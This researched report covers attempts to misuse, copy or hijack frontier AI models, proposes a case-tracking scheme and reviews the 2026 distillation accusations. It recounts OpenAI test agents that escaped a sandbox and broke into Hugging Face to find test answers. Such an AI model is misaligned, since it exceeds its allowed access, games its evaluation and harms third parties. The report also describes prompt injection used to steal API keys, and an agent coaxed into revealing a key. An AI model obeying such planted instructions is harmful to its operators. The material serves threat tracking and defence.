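# State and Non-State Attempts to Hijack or Misuse Frontier AI Systems, and How to Track Them Through 2028

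## What counts as hijacking or misusing a frontier AI system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build these models and sell access to them over the internet. Intelligence services, rival AI companies, criminal groups, hacktivists (people who break into computers for a political cause) and lone individuals have tried to use the models for harm, copy them, or turn them against the people who run them. Much of what outsiders know about this comes from the developers' own publications, such as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026.

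Anyone tracking whether the hijacking and misuse of frontier AI systems is growing over several years has to decide what to count. That depends on how people build and access a model, because an adversary can do different things at each stage.

### From training data to agents

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning a very large amount of text, images and other data, much of it from the public internet. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they feed this data to a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. The weights are stored as numbers in a file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, and without spending the hundreds of millions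 of dollars it now costs to develop a leading system from scratch. In post-training, developers then use selected examples and rewards to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

Customers rarely use a model directly. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is the system that OpenAI built around several models, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Businesses often use an application programming interface (API) instead, which lets their software send requests under a secret key that identifies the paying customer. In both cases, the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can then run such an open-weight model unobserved. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line. Software carries out the step the model proposes, returns the result to the model, and repeats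 the process. The developer's safeguards are the training, filters, account checks and monitoring it uses to prevent harmful use.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, mainly distinguishes attacks on training from attacks on a model already in service. During training, an adversary can plant material in the data, because developers scrape so much of it from public sources. Once the weights exist, an intruder or an employee can steal them. An adversary with an account or a stolen key can ask the model for harmful help, or collect its answers in bulk to train a rival model. Adversaries can also attack agents through the web pages, emails and files they read. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an agent can mistake a sentence in a web page for an instruction. The taxonomy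 compares this to a security flaw that has affected databases for decades.

### Misuse, copying and theft, hijacking

Misuse means using a model to cause harm, through ordinary or stolen access. A China-based app studio used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people on a service the studio advertised as fully human. Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001, one of the labels it gives to groups it has observed abusing its models.

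Vassilev and colleagues also have a category called misuse, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions on a model's output. The dating studio hardly needed to get around them, because its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app and the deception was not visible in any single exchange. A definition based on broken safeguards would therefore not cover this case.

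Copying and theft means obtaining a model, or a substitute for it, without permission. The direct way is to steal the model's weights, and the other is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models, but distillation becomes illicit when someone harvests another company's answers at scale without permission. Anthropic attributes a campaign of over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and reports that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train its Qwen models.

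Hijacking means turning someone else's model or agent against its operator, by planting instructions or tampering with it. A Russian-speaking criminal actor, GTG-50020, planted instructions in the automated test environment of a company that sells AI services. The actor used them to extract the credentials held there, including the company's API keys for models from several developers.

The same actor then used the stolen keys to run its own attacks, which is misuse, and tried to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Operations fairly often span more than one family in this way, so a record needs to allow more than one attack type.

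### The case record

This report counts cases. A case is one actor's connected activity, from its first attempt to its last, however many accounts, messages or victims it involves. Without a rule like this, the numbers would mean very little, because Alibaba's campaign, for example, could be counted as 151 million exchanges, several thousand fraudulent accounts, or one case.

Whether to count related groups as one actor is sometimes a judgement call. Anthropic treated several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, as parts of one operation because their approaches and aims matched, though they seemed to use their own tools. Counting the clusters separately would give a higher total from the same facts. The safest course is to keep the grouping used by the organization that reported the case, and to note it.

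Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This classification suits techniques, but an event also has a date, a victim and an outcome, so the rest of this report uses a record with six fields for each event.

| Field | What goes in | Entry for GTG-50020 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the activity took place, and separately when somebody published it | Some time from December 2025 to August 2026; published September 2026 |
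| Actor class | State, company, criminal group, hacktivist, individual, unknown, or no adversary | Criminal |
| Attack type | One or more of the three families, in order | Hijacking, then misuse with stolen keys |
| Target | The model, agent, organisation or people the actor was after | An AI vendor; then about thirty AI companies; an unreleased Claude model |
| Stage reached | Attempt, access, effect or harm, for each target | Harm at the first vendor; attempt only for the unreleased model |
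| Strength of evidence | Who observed it, who else confirmed it, and how sure the reporter is of the actor | One developer's account of its own investigation |

The four stages mean slightly different things in each family. In misuse, for instance, "access" means that the model gives the harmful help, because a paying customer has a working account from the first day.

| Stage | Misuse | Copying and theft | Hijacking |
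|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The actor asks for harmful help and does not get it | The actor tries to collect answers or reach the weights, and fails | The actor plants instructions or data, and no model acts on them |
| Access | The model gives the help | Answers or weights reach the actor | The model or agent starts to follow the actor |
| Effect | The actor uses the help in a real operation | The actor has a working copy or a better model of its own | The agent completes what the actor wanted |
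| Harm | A person or organisation loses money, data or safety | The developer or a third party suffers a loss | The operator or a third party suffers a loss |

On this scale, the dating apps clearly reached the "effect" level. Harm is likely, because users bought coins to keep chatting with people who did not exist, but Anthropic gave no figure for their losses.

### Why attempts need their own column

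After the first vendor, GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using the same method with small changes. It also tried more than a dozen ways to get the unreleased Claude model, all of which failed, according to Anthropic. A count of attempts could include thirty or more incidents, while a count of successes would include only one robbed vendor and leave out the fact that a criminal group now wants unreleased models.

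Automation makes attempts easy to repeat, so their number can rise sharply without any increase in danger. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the danger is low, either. One AI lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand test requests, each with a different trick for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

A refused request is also poor evidence of an attempt. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it gave the attack logs to commercial frontier models for analysis. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Treating every blocked request as an attempt would have counted the victim's requests too. A request should therefore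 count as an attempt only if there is some other sign of intent, such as a stated goal or a known actor.

### Harm without an adversary

AI systems also do damage through error and bad design, but Vassilev and colleagues leave such failures out of their taxonomy. This report also excludes them and counts a case only if a person or group intended the harm or theft. An employee who copies the weights qualifies. A case is harder to classify when an agent behaves just like an attacker but nobody directed it at the victim.

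On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it did not know which model powered the agents. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* wrote of "attackers" who might have used a hosted or an open-weight model. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as a sign of a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. A day later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing, with reduced safeguards, how well the models could exploit security flaws. The agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test's answers. In its technical report of August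 2026, OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

A tracker should record such an event with the actor class "no adversary", leave the attack type blank, fill in the other fields as usual, and exclude it from every count of adversary activity. The event still belongs in the file because it shows what agents could do for someone who deploys them on purpose, a prospect OpenAI raises. On July 16, the correct entry was "unknown", and the record should keep that dated entry beside the later correction. A victim's logs hold commands, credentials and network addresses, which can look much the same whether a person chose the target, a person set a loose goal and left the rest to the agent (which Anthropic often sees in data theft), or nobody wanted the break-in. Whoever ran the agent has the evidence to distinguish these cases: the task it received, its reasoning,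 and the safeguards in force. The research organisation METR wants investigators to establish these facts, among others, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In this case, the question was settled on July 20, when OpenAI found credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. If the company running the agents had not investigated, or had not disclosed what it found, the case would probably still be recorded as an attack by an unknown actor.

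### Who can see what

The developer of a hosted model has the best view of its use, since requests, answers and account details pass through its service. According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic finds cases through detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, and will name the actor only "where the evidence allows". Often the evidence is not enough to identify the actor. Activity on a stolen key points to the key's rightful owner. Reseller networks, which pass customers' requests through accounts they do not legitimately hold, mix several customers together. For example, some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The dating studio gave different jobs to different developers' models, so each developer saw only part of the operation. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer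 cannot see that use at all.

A company can have the data and still not act on it. OpenAI received an alert about its agents' behaviour on June 27, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

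Cloud hosts also have part of the evidence. The dating studio ran its servers on Google Cloud, and one ShinyHunters affiliate rented ten Amazon machines to search mobile apps for credentials. A host knows who rents a machine and roughly where its traffic goes, but usually not what the tenant asks a model hosted elsewhere. Victims see the intrusion in detail but, as at Hugging Face, may learn nothing about the model behind it.

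Governments receive reports from victims and developers, and they have intelligence services and legal powers that no company has. Anthropic nonetheless argues that AI providers will keep gaining insight into real-world use that governments lack. The company has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because the conversations take place on the providers' systems.

Outside researchers can mostly study only what others let them see. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days on OpenAI's premises to study the Hugging Face incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI could redact what they published. They report that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They say their investigation covered June 26 to July 13, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its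 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Both periods exclude May, when, according to OpenAI, agents in its research environment were already reaching the internet without permission.

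## Sorting the adversaries by means, motive and access

To classify an actor, a tracker has to judge the actor's motive, resources and access. The motive usually shows in the choice of targets and in what happens to the stolen material. Criminals sell it or demand a ransom, hacktivists publish it, and spies mostly keep quiet about it. Resources are staff, time, money and tools. Access includes accounts and keys, a job at an AI company, and the legal power to make a telephone company hand over its records.

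These clues can conflict. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, GTG-10007, who probably live in Changsha and include two undergraduates. The group ran thirteen AI agents that collected foreign military and government material on a schedule, which looks like work for a state. But one of the students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, and the group aimed its hands-on break-ins only at victims inside China. Anthropic calls this espionage but names no sponsor. The right entry for the sponsor is "unknown", with a note on the possible state link, until somebody finds evidence of a client.

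### RAND's scale of means

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) provides a scale for ranking adversaries by resources. The research organisation devised it to judge who could steal a frontier model's weights, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scale has five operational capacity levels (OC1 to OC5). Each level covers operations that are at most about as capable as a given number of people working for a given time on a given budget.

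| Level | Staff | Time | Budget | What they start with | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organisation | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees |
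| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of publicly known methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, plus access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

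An OC level describes one operation, so a country has no fixed level. The most capable states can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they save OC5 effort for a handful of priorities. A capable hacker group may put only OC2 effort into a minor target. Insiders are rated OC3, the same as criminal syndicates, despite having much less money and expertise, because defending against either takes about the same investment.

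The estimated cost of an attack can be misleading. An analyst might value an attack on a web browser at $500,000, the cost of buying or developing the exploit. A state that already has the exploit pays far less each time it reuses it, which RAND lists among the reasons assessments may underestimate the threat.

The scale has changed very little since. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the five definitions unchanged and applied them to the theft of techniques and know-how, which a person can pass on in conversation. Their experts, who met in May 2025, thought even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees, because these routes depend on the defender's mistakes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for buildings that could protect trained models from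 the most advanced states, at the other end of the scale.

### The classes of adversary

State intelligence and security services mostly want AI systems as extra staff to write malware, translate, and sift the information they collect. They can combine a model with government databases, intercepted messages and informants. In the first seven months of 2026, for example, Anthropic disrupted a local Chinese state security bureau's use of Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau had turned the workflow into a manual for its staff.

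Contractors and state-linked companies do similar work for pay, with whatever access the client gives them. In the same months, Anthropic banned a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who was using Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. A tracker should record such a case as "state" when the reporter ties the work to a government client, and note the reporter's confidence, which is often modest. For example, Anthropic had only low confidence that the actor behind GTG-14010, a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria, was a contractor rather than a state security organ.

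Rival AI developers want the answers and reasoning of another company's models as training material, as in Alibaba's campaign of May to July 2026. Stolen techniques are also more useful to them than to most adversaries. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them could still sell it. Rival developers can gain access through ordinary accounts, resellers and people they hire from the competitor.

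Commercial spyware and influence firms want to build a product cheaply and sell it to several clients. They use paid accounts, public social media and any data a customer supplies. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was being used to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The entry for such a firm is "company" unless the evidence identifies the government that ordered the work.

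Organised criminals want money, and AI access is now one of the things they steal and sell. They can resell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at someone else's expense. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, sold cheap "Claude" access that actually led to a different model, while also stealing its customers' Anthropic credentials.

Hacktivists want to expose or embarrass an opponent, and are usually limited to what they can find or steal. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking actor, GTG-50029, used Claude, accessed with stolen keys, to attack European political parties, media and think tanks.

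Other lone individuals have varied motives and often only consumer accounts. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news in favour of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic, which published the case in September 2026, found no proof that the party was involved. Extremists may want propaganda, targets or help with weapons. Their resources range from one person's savings to those of the well-resourced terrorist organisations that RAND puts at OC3. In the case record, a lone extremist is an "individual", and the motive goes in a note.

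Insiders may act for money, out of grievance or out of loyalty to someone else, and they already have the access that other adversaries must obtain. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Someone who already has a copy of a model can leak it without breaking in. The record also has to show whom the insider was really working for, because a planted employee should be classed with the state or company that sent them.

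### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large amount of internet traffic, treats these four as the main state actors, according to ITPro's *Cloudflare warns state-backed hackers are weaponizing legitimate enterprise ecosystems*. The comparison below combines cases from Anthropic's September 2026 report with work by TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security arm. The North Korean row is based only on work by Trend Micro and TrendAI.

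| Country | What its actors wanted | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| China | Reports on dissidents, Uyghurs and religious groups; weapons software; better exploits | Local police and security bureaux, contractors, defence researchers, hacking groups |
| Russia | Ukrainian government secrets and drone technology; propaganda abroad; goods for its defence industry | An espionage group, state media staff, a procurement manager |
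| Iran | Propaganda; surveillance of Iranians; profiles of Israelis; the positions of US warships | State propaganda bodies, units tied to paramilitary and security agencies |
| North Korea | Money for the state and its missile programme | State-aligned hackers |

China's use of AI extends furthest down the bureaucracy, to a municipal cyber police unit and individual analysts. Its hacking groups have also used AI for more than office work. TrendAI (2026) detected one AI agent that explored a target's network and moved through it independently. It also reports that states used AI in more stages of their intrusions in the first half of 2026 than in any earlier half-year it had tracked.

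Russia's cases mostly relate to the war in Ukraine, though its propaganda also reached the Central African Republic, Moldova and Latin America. Iran's cases target both enemies abroad and its own population. Some cost little to carry out, such as one in which an actor built surveillance malware using free Claude accounts spread over sixteen single-person organisations. TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) predicts that Iranian activity will rise and fall with regional tension, which makes it harder to extrapolate than China's routine monitoring.

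North Korea doesn't appear in Anthropic's published cyber, influence, surveillance or weapons cases, but this is weak evidence that it uses AI less, because its hackers might use other models. Trend Micro's *2025 APT Report* describes it as automating cybercrime to pay for state priorities, and TrendAI describes it as a nuclear-armed state that gets part of its money from cyber theft.

The number of published cases per country is therefore a poor measure of national strength. Anthropic sees those who used Claude and got caught, while a security vendor sees what reaches the systems it monitors. The official estimates that RAND cites are older and quite crude. In 2023, for example, the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, a figure that gives an idea of the size of the workforce but not of how many of them use AI.

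### Why access matters more than owning the best model

The cases suggest that the greatest threat does not come from the countries with the best models. In all but one of the misuse cases Anthropic published, the actors used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which it sells to ordinary customers. The exception, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models.

China has a self-sustaining AI industry, according to Trend Micro, but Chinese police, security officials and contractors still used an American model. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propagandists got in with virtual private networks and foreign phone numbers. GTG-50029 had no model and apparently didn't pay for access, but it ran its campaign for a month on other people's keys. These actors were limited by their ability to get and keep an account. For a tracker, changes in the supply of stolen keys and resold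 accounts are probably a better guide to who can act than a ranking of national AI industries.

Owning a model matters more once the developer notices the misuse, because a ban can't take away an actor's own copy. The Malian platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant who built it did not shut it down. A Chinese defence researcher who wrote software for suppressing air defences likewise connected it to a model on an internal network, as well as to Claude. Access to a hosted model is enough to start an operation, but a state that wants to run one for years has good reason to keep its own model, even a weaker one.

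### Has AI levelled states and small groups?

Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In places it goes further, writing that the main difference between criminal groups and states is "no longer sophistication but intent".

The first claim has a fair amount of support. GTG-50029 was one person who tracked 42 targets and got inside at least 14. A ShinyHunters affiliate took login tokens covering more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. By volume alone, these two look much like GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations.

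In perhaps the most striking example, one of the Changsha group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a single month. In 2024, RAND's experts gave an OC3 operation a 20 to 40 percent chance of having zero-days at scale, and an OC5 operation more than 80 percent. Many of the group's findings may be worthless, but the group's own lab tests confirmed several flaws in a major security product.

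According to TrendAI's roundup, many actors now rent malware or share tools. This is another reason to distrust skill as a clue to who is behind an intrusion, and it applies whether or not the attackers use AI.

This evidence is limited because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases, so skilled actors would stand out in every class even if most criminals and hacktivists remained clumsy. Anthropic also judged, without a measured comparison, that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The cases can't show the most that states can do, because their best teams may never use Claude. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

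Anthropic also relied partly on the attackers' methods when it tied GTG-20006 to Russia. The Russian-speaking operator's methods and choice of targets fitted Russian state espionage, and public reporting linked the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Methods still help identify an attacker, at least when combined with targets, but skill alone is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

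The second claim, that only intent separates the classes, seems too strong, because states still have at least four advantages that other actors don't get from a better model.

One difference between state groups and criminals is patience. Cloudflare has seen Chinese groups move away from bulk data theft towards long-term footholds that they could later use for spying or disruption. The ShinyHunters affiliates typically went for customer databases as soon as they got in, and one breach took only hours from first access to bulk theft. Criminals could wait too, but they have to earn something in the meantime.

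The ability to use human agents also separates the strongest adversaries from the rest. RAND's experts gave even OC3 operations at most a 20 percent chance of placing their own candidate in a job at the target, against more than 80 percent for OC5. The gap was equally wide for getting past physical access controls and for putting pressure on the target through organisations it depends on. AI narrows some of this gap. In GTG-14010, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria, with real-time translation and coaching in the local dialect. But the operator also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, and a threat to those relatives only works with the help of Chinese domestic security.

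Legal power over companies works in a similar way. A single consultant could write the Malian platform with Claude, but the platform collects data from all three national mobile networks, on roughly 25 million SIM cards, and a hacktivist with the same code would not have access to those networks. RAND adds that AI companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

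A state's last advantage is protection from arrest, which falls under the "legal cover" that RAND counts among a state's resources. One French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server, several messaging credentials and a proxy password. Such mistakes can lead to the arrest of a criminal within reach of the police, while an intelligence officer working in their own country can switch to another server and continue.

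Despite all this, RAND's scale remains more useful than its labels. Each level is a comparison, so one person who uses AI to do the work of ten professionals over several months is running an OC3 operation, even though the title of that level mentions cybercrime syndicates. RAND treats the titles as examples and lets the definitions override them. But the level no longer reliably identifies the type of actor, so an OC3 break-in is now weak evidence of a syndicate.

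A harder problem is that the scale combines money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access into one level, and each level is supposed to include everything the lower ones can do. A hacktivist with good AI agents may write software at OC3 level but have only an OC1 actor's chance of getting a spy hired. It makes more sense for the record to give an OC level for the computer work alone, and to list separately any sign of resources that only a state has, such as pressure on relatives, access to a national phone network or a planted employee. Those signs and the motive should decide the actor class. Skill can support the decision, but an entry with no other evidence stays "unknown".

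## Stolen access, and copying a model through its interface

Most adversaries who misuse a frontier model don't own one, so they need a working account or API key. Criminals now sell both on underground forums. AI companies that want to copy a rival's model by collecting its answers use the same supply, and sometimes the same accounts.

### The market in access

Developers often accidentally leave API keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, and Anthropic reports that criminals constantly search these places. Malware built to steal browser passwords now also looks for the settings files of AI coding assistants, which sometimes contain keys in plain text, according to Google research reported by SecurityBrief US. Google found more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services, on one attacker's exposed server, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating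 credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

Other sellers open their own accounts. Researchers at Okta, an identity security company, studied a service called Poison Claude that opens accounts to collect free credits, such as the $100 bonus Amazon offers on its model-rental service. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), the service pools these accounts, routes customers' requests through them and charges 5 to 15 percent of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users, 872 of them active. The researchers found more than half a dozen such services.

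When a developer bans one account in a reseller's pool, the reseller switches to another. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, some sellers promise a free replacement if a customer's account stops working, and Google has seen discounts of up to 97 percent.

Google calls the criminal versions "LLM Mixers" (an LLM is a large language model). One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys. In under eight hours, one of Jet Night's suppliers sent over half a million requests to AI models, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. Google also found that one group breaks into companies and another runs the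 storefront.

An intruder in a company's cloud account can copy its keys and also run AI services there. In one case, the intruder got in with an access token that a developer had left exposed, switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise service, requested more graphics processors and ran several large machines at the victim's expense. The intruder also set up an AI system that worked on the victim's own data, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese account of Google's September 2026 report. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, a term that also covers the use of stolen keys. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, saw charges of more than $100,000 in one day and total bills of up to $1 million.

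UNC6508, an espionage group that Google links to China, has targeted universities and organisations doing medical or military research in North America. Google suspects that the group also ran AI models inside cloud environments it had already breached, which would have given it free computing power and reduced outside monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). This kind of misuse can be harder to track than the use of a stolen key. A developer can see the requests that arrive on a stolen key, but if an intruder installs an open-weight model on a victim's machines, only the victim and the cloud host have much chance of noticing.

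### What stolen access is worth

According to Anthropic, a stolen AI credential is valuable because the thief can sell it, run attacks at someone else's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. One attacker found an exposed control page for one of METR's agents and got the agent to reveal a key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits. The hacktivist GTG-50029 switched between stolen keys so that the campaign's traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic.

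Victims are billed at the official price, so their bills are a poor measure of what criminals earn. Jet Night would need to sell roughly 16,000 monthly subscriptions to match the bill its supplier ran up for one victim in eight hours. The same incident can also appear in several publications. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions an organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million, and Google describes a similar sum in the Jet Night case. Neither source names the victim, so a tracker should not count these as two cases without further details.

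People who buy cheap access can become victims themselves. GTG-50021, a group that sold fake "Claude" access, gave its customers software that stole their Anthropic account credentials, then sold those credentials to other resellers. This counts as one criminal case of misuse, regardless of how many customers the group robbed, and it reached the "harm" stage.

Anthropic describes a similar scheme in which the malware stayed on the victim's computer. If the victim reset a stolen login, the malware sent the new one to the attacker. If a key leaks again after a reset, the new leak may therefore be part of the earlier case.

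Google reported in September 2026 that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account had more than doubled during the year, a rare measure of the market as a whole. Demand centred on Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin. Google also saw more buyers and more sellers, which suggests that prices rose because demand grew faster than supply, not simply because stolen accounts became scarce.

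Still, buyers may not pay the advertised price, and the average also rises if sellers offer more premium accounts. Official prices have gone up too, according to Okta's *signing in without actually signing in*. A better measure would be the price of one type of account, tracked over time as a share of its official price.

### From collected answers to a student model

Some customers of this market mainly want millions of answers to train another model on, a process called distillation. The teacher model answers a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and software saves each prompt with its answer. The developer of the new model, called the student, then removes poor examples and trains it to reproduce the remaining answers.

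In the most common form, called supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable, by minimising the sum of −log *p* over all the tokens in the collected answers, where *p* is the probability the student gave to each one. With enough examples, the student starts to handle new tasks of the same kind much as the teacher would. Training does not copy the teacher's weights, so the student only imitates the teacher, and the quality of the imitation also depends on the student.

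The most valuable material is the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer, because these steps show the student how to reach a solution. Google and Anthropic therefore give customers only a summary of the reasoning, and much of the illicit activity consists of attempts to obtain the full text.

A developer running a distillation campaign can also use the teacher model to grade or edit text, so some exchanges don't produce examples for the student model to copy. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai, had Claude judge its models' outputs and clean up harvested reasoning, and Xiaomi had Claude grade answers.

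Licensed distillation uses the same technique with the model owner's permission, and Google Cloud sells it as a service. Companies differ on which unauthorised distillation they count. Google treats any unauthorised distillation from Gemini as a breach of its terms of service, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports attempts by private companies and researchers all over the world. Anthropic counts only covert, industrial-scale campaigns, which it says fraud typically makes possible. Google would therefore count a researcher who collects a few thousand answers through an ordinary account, but Anthropic would not. A tracker should record separately whether the actor had permission and whether it used fraud to gain access.

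### The accusations of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's data to train a rival model. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. The same month, Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning, but did not say who was behind it.

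Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* that Anthropic had sent a letter dated June 10 to two US senators, accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies.

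Alibaba mainly sent its own requests to Claude through fake accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, then showed them Claude's answers. Both companies also ran pipelines to extract Claude's reasoning for training. One of the forwarded DeepSeek requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database, so someone working with Russian defence data had unknowingly sent them to an American company.

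Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to generate training data. SenseTime bought users' conversations from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged them. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect conversations, because the service offers only Anthropic and OpenAI models and none of MiniMax's own. The inference is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than seeing a training pipeline in operation.

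In April, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A State Department cable then told American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Techedt, *US escalates AI theft claims against Chinese developers*).

On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Anthropic's list of seven companies omits StepFun but includes Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not on the agencies' list.

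The agencies added that the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity. Knowing about the activity is very different from directing it, so the actor class in these cases should remain "company".

Most of the published replies have come from Chinese officials. In July, Liu Bin of the Chinese foreign ministry said that some countries placed too much emphasis on distillation, and he called that emphasis wrong and unproductive, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,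 in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

When Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not answered the same newspaper's request for comment. They instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who said the US was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime less than three months later.

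### Comparing the volumes

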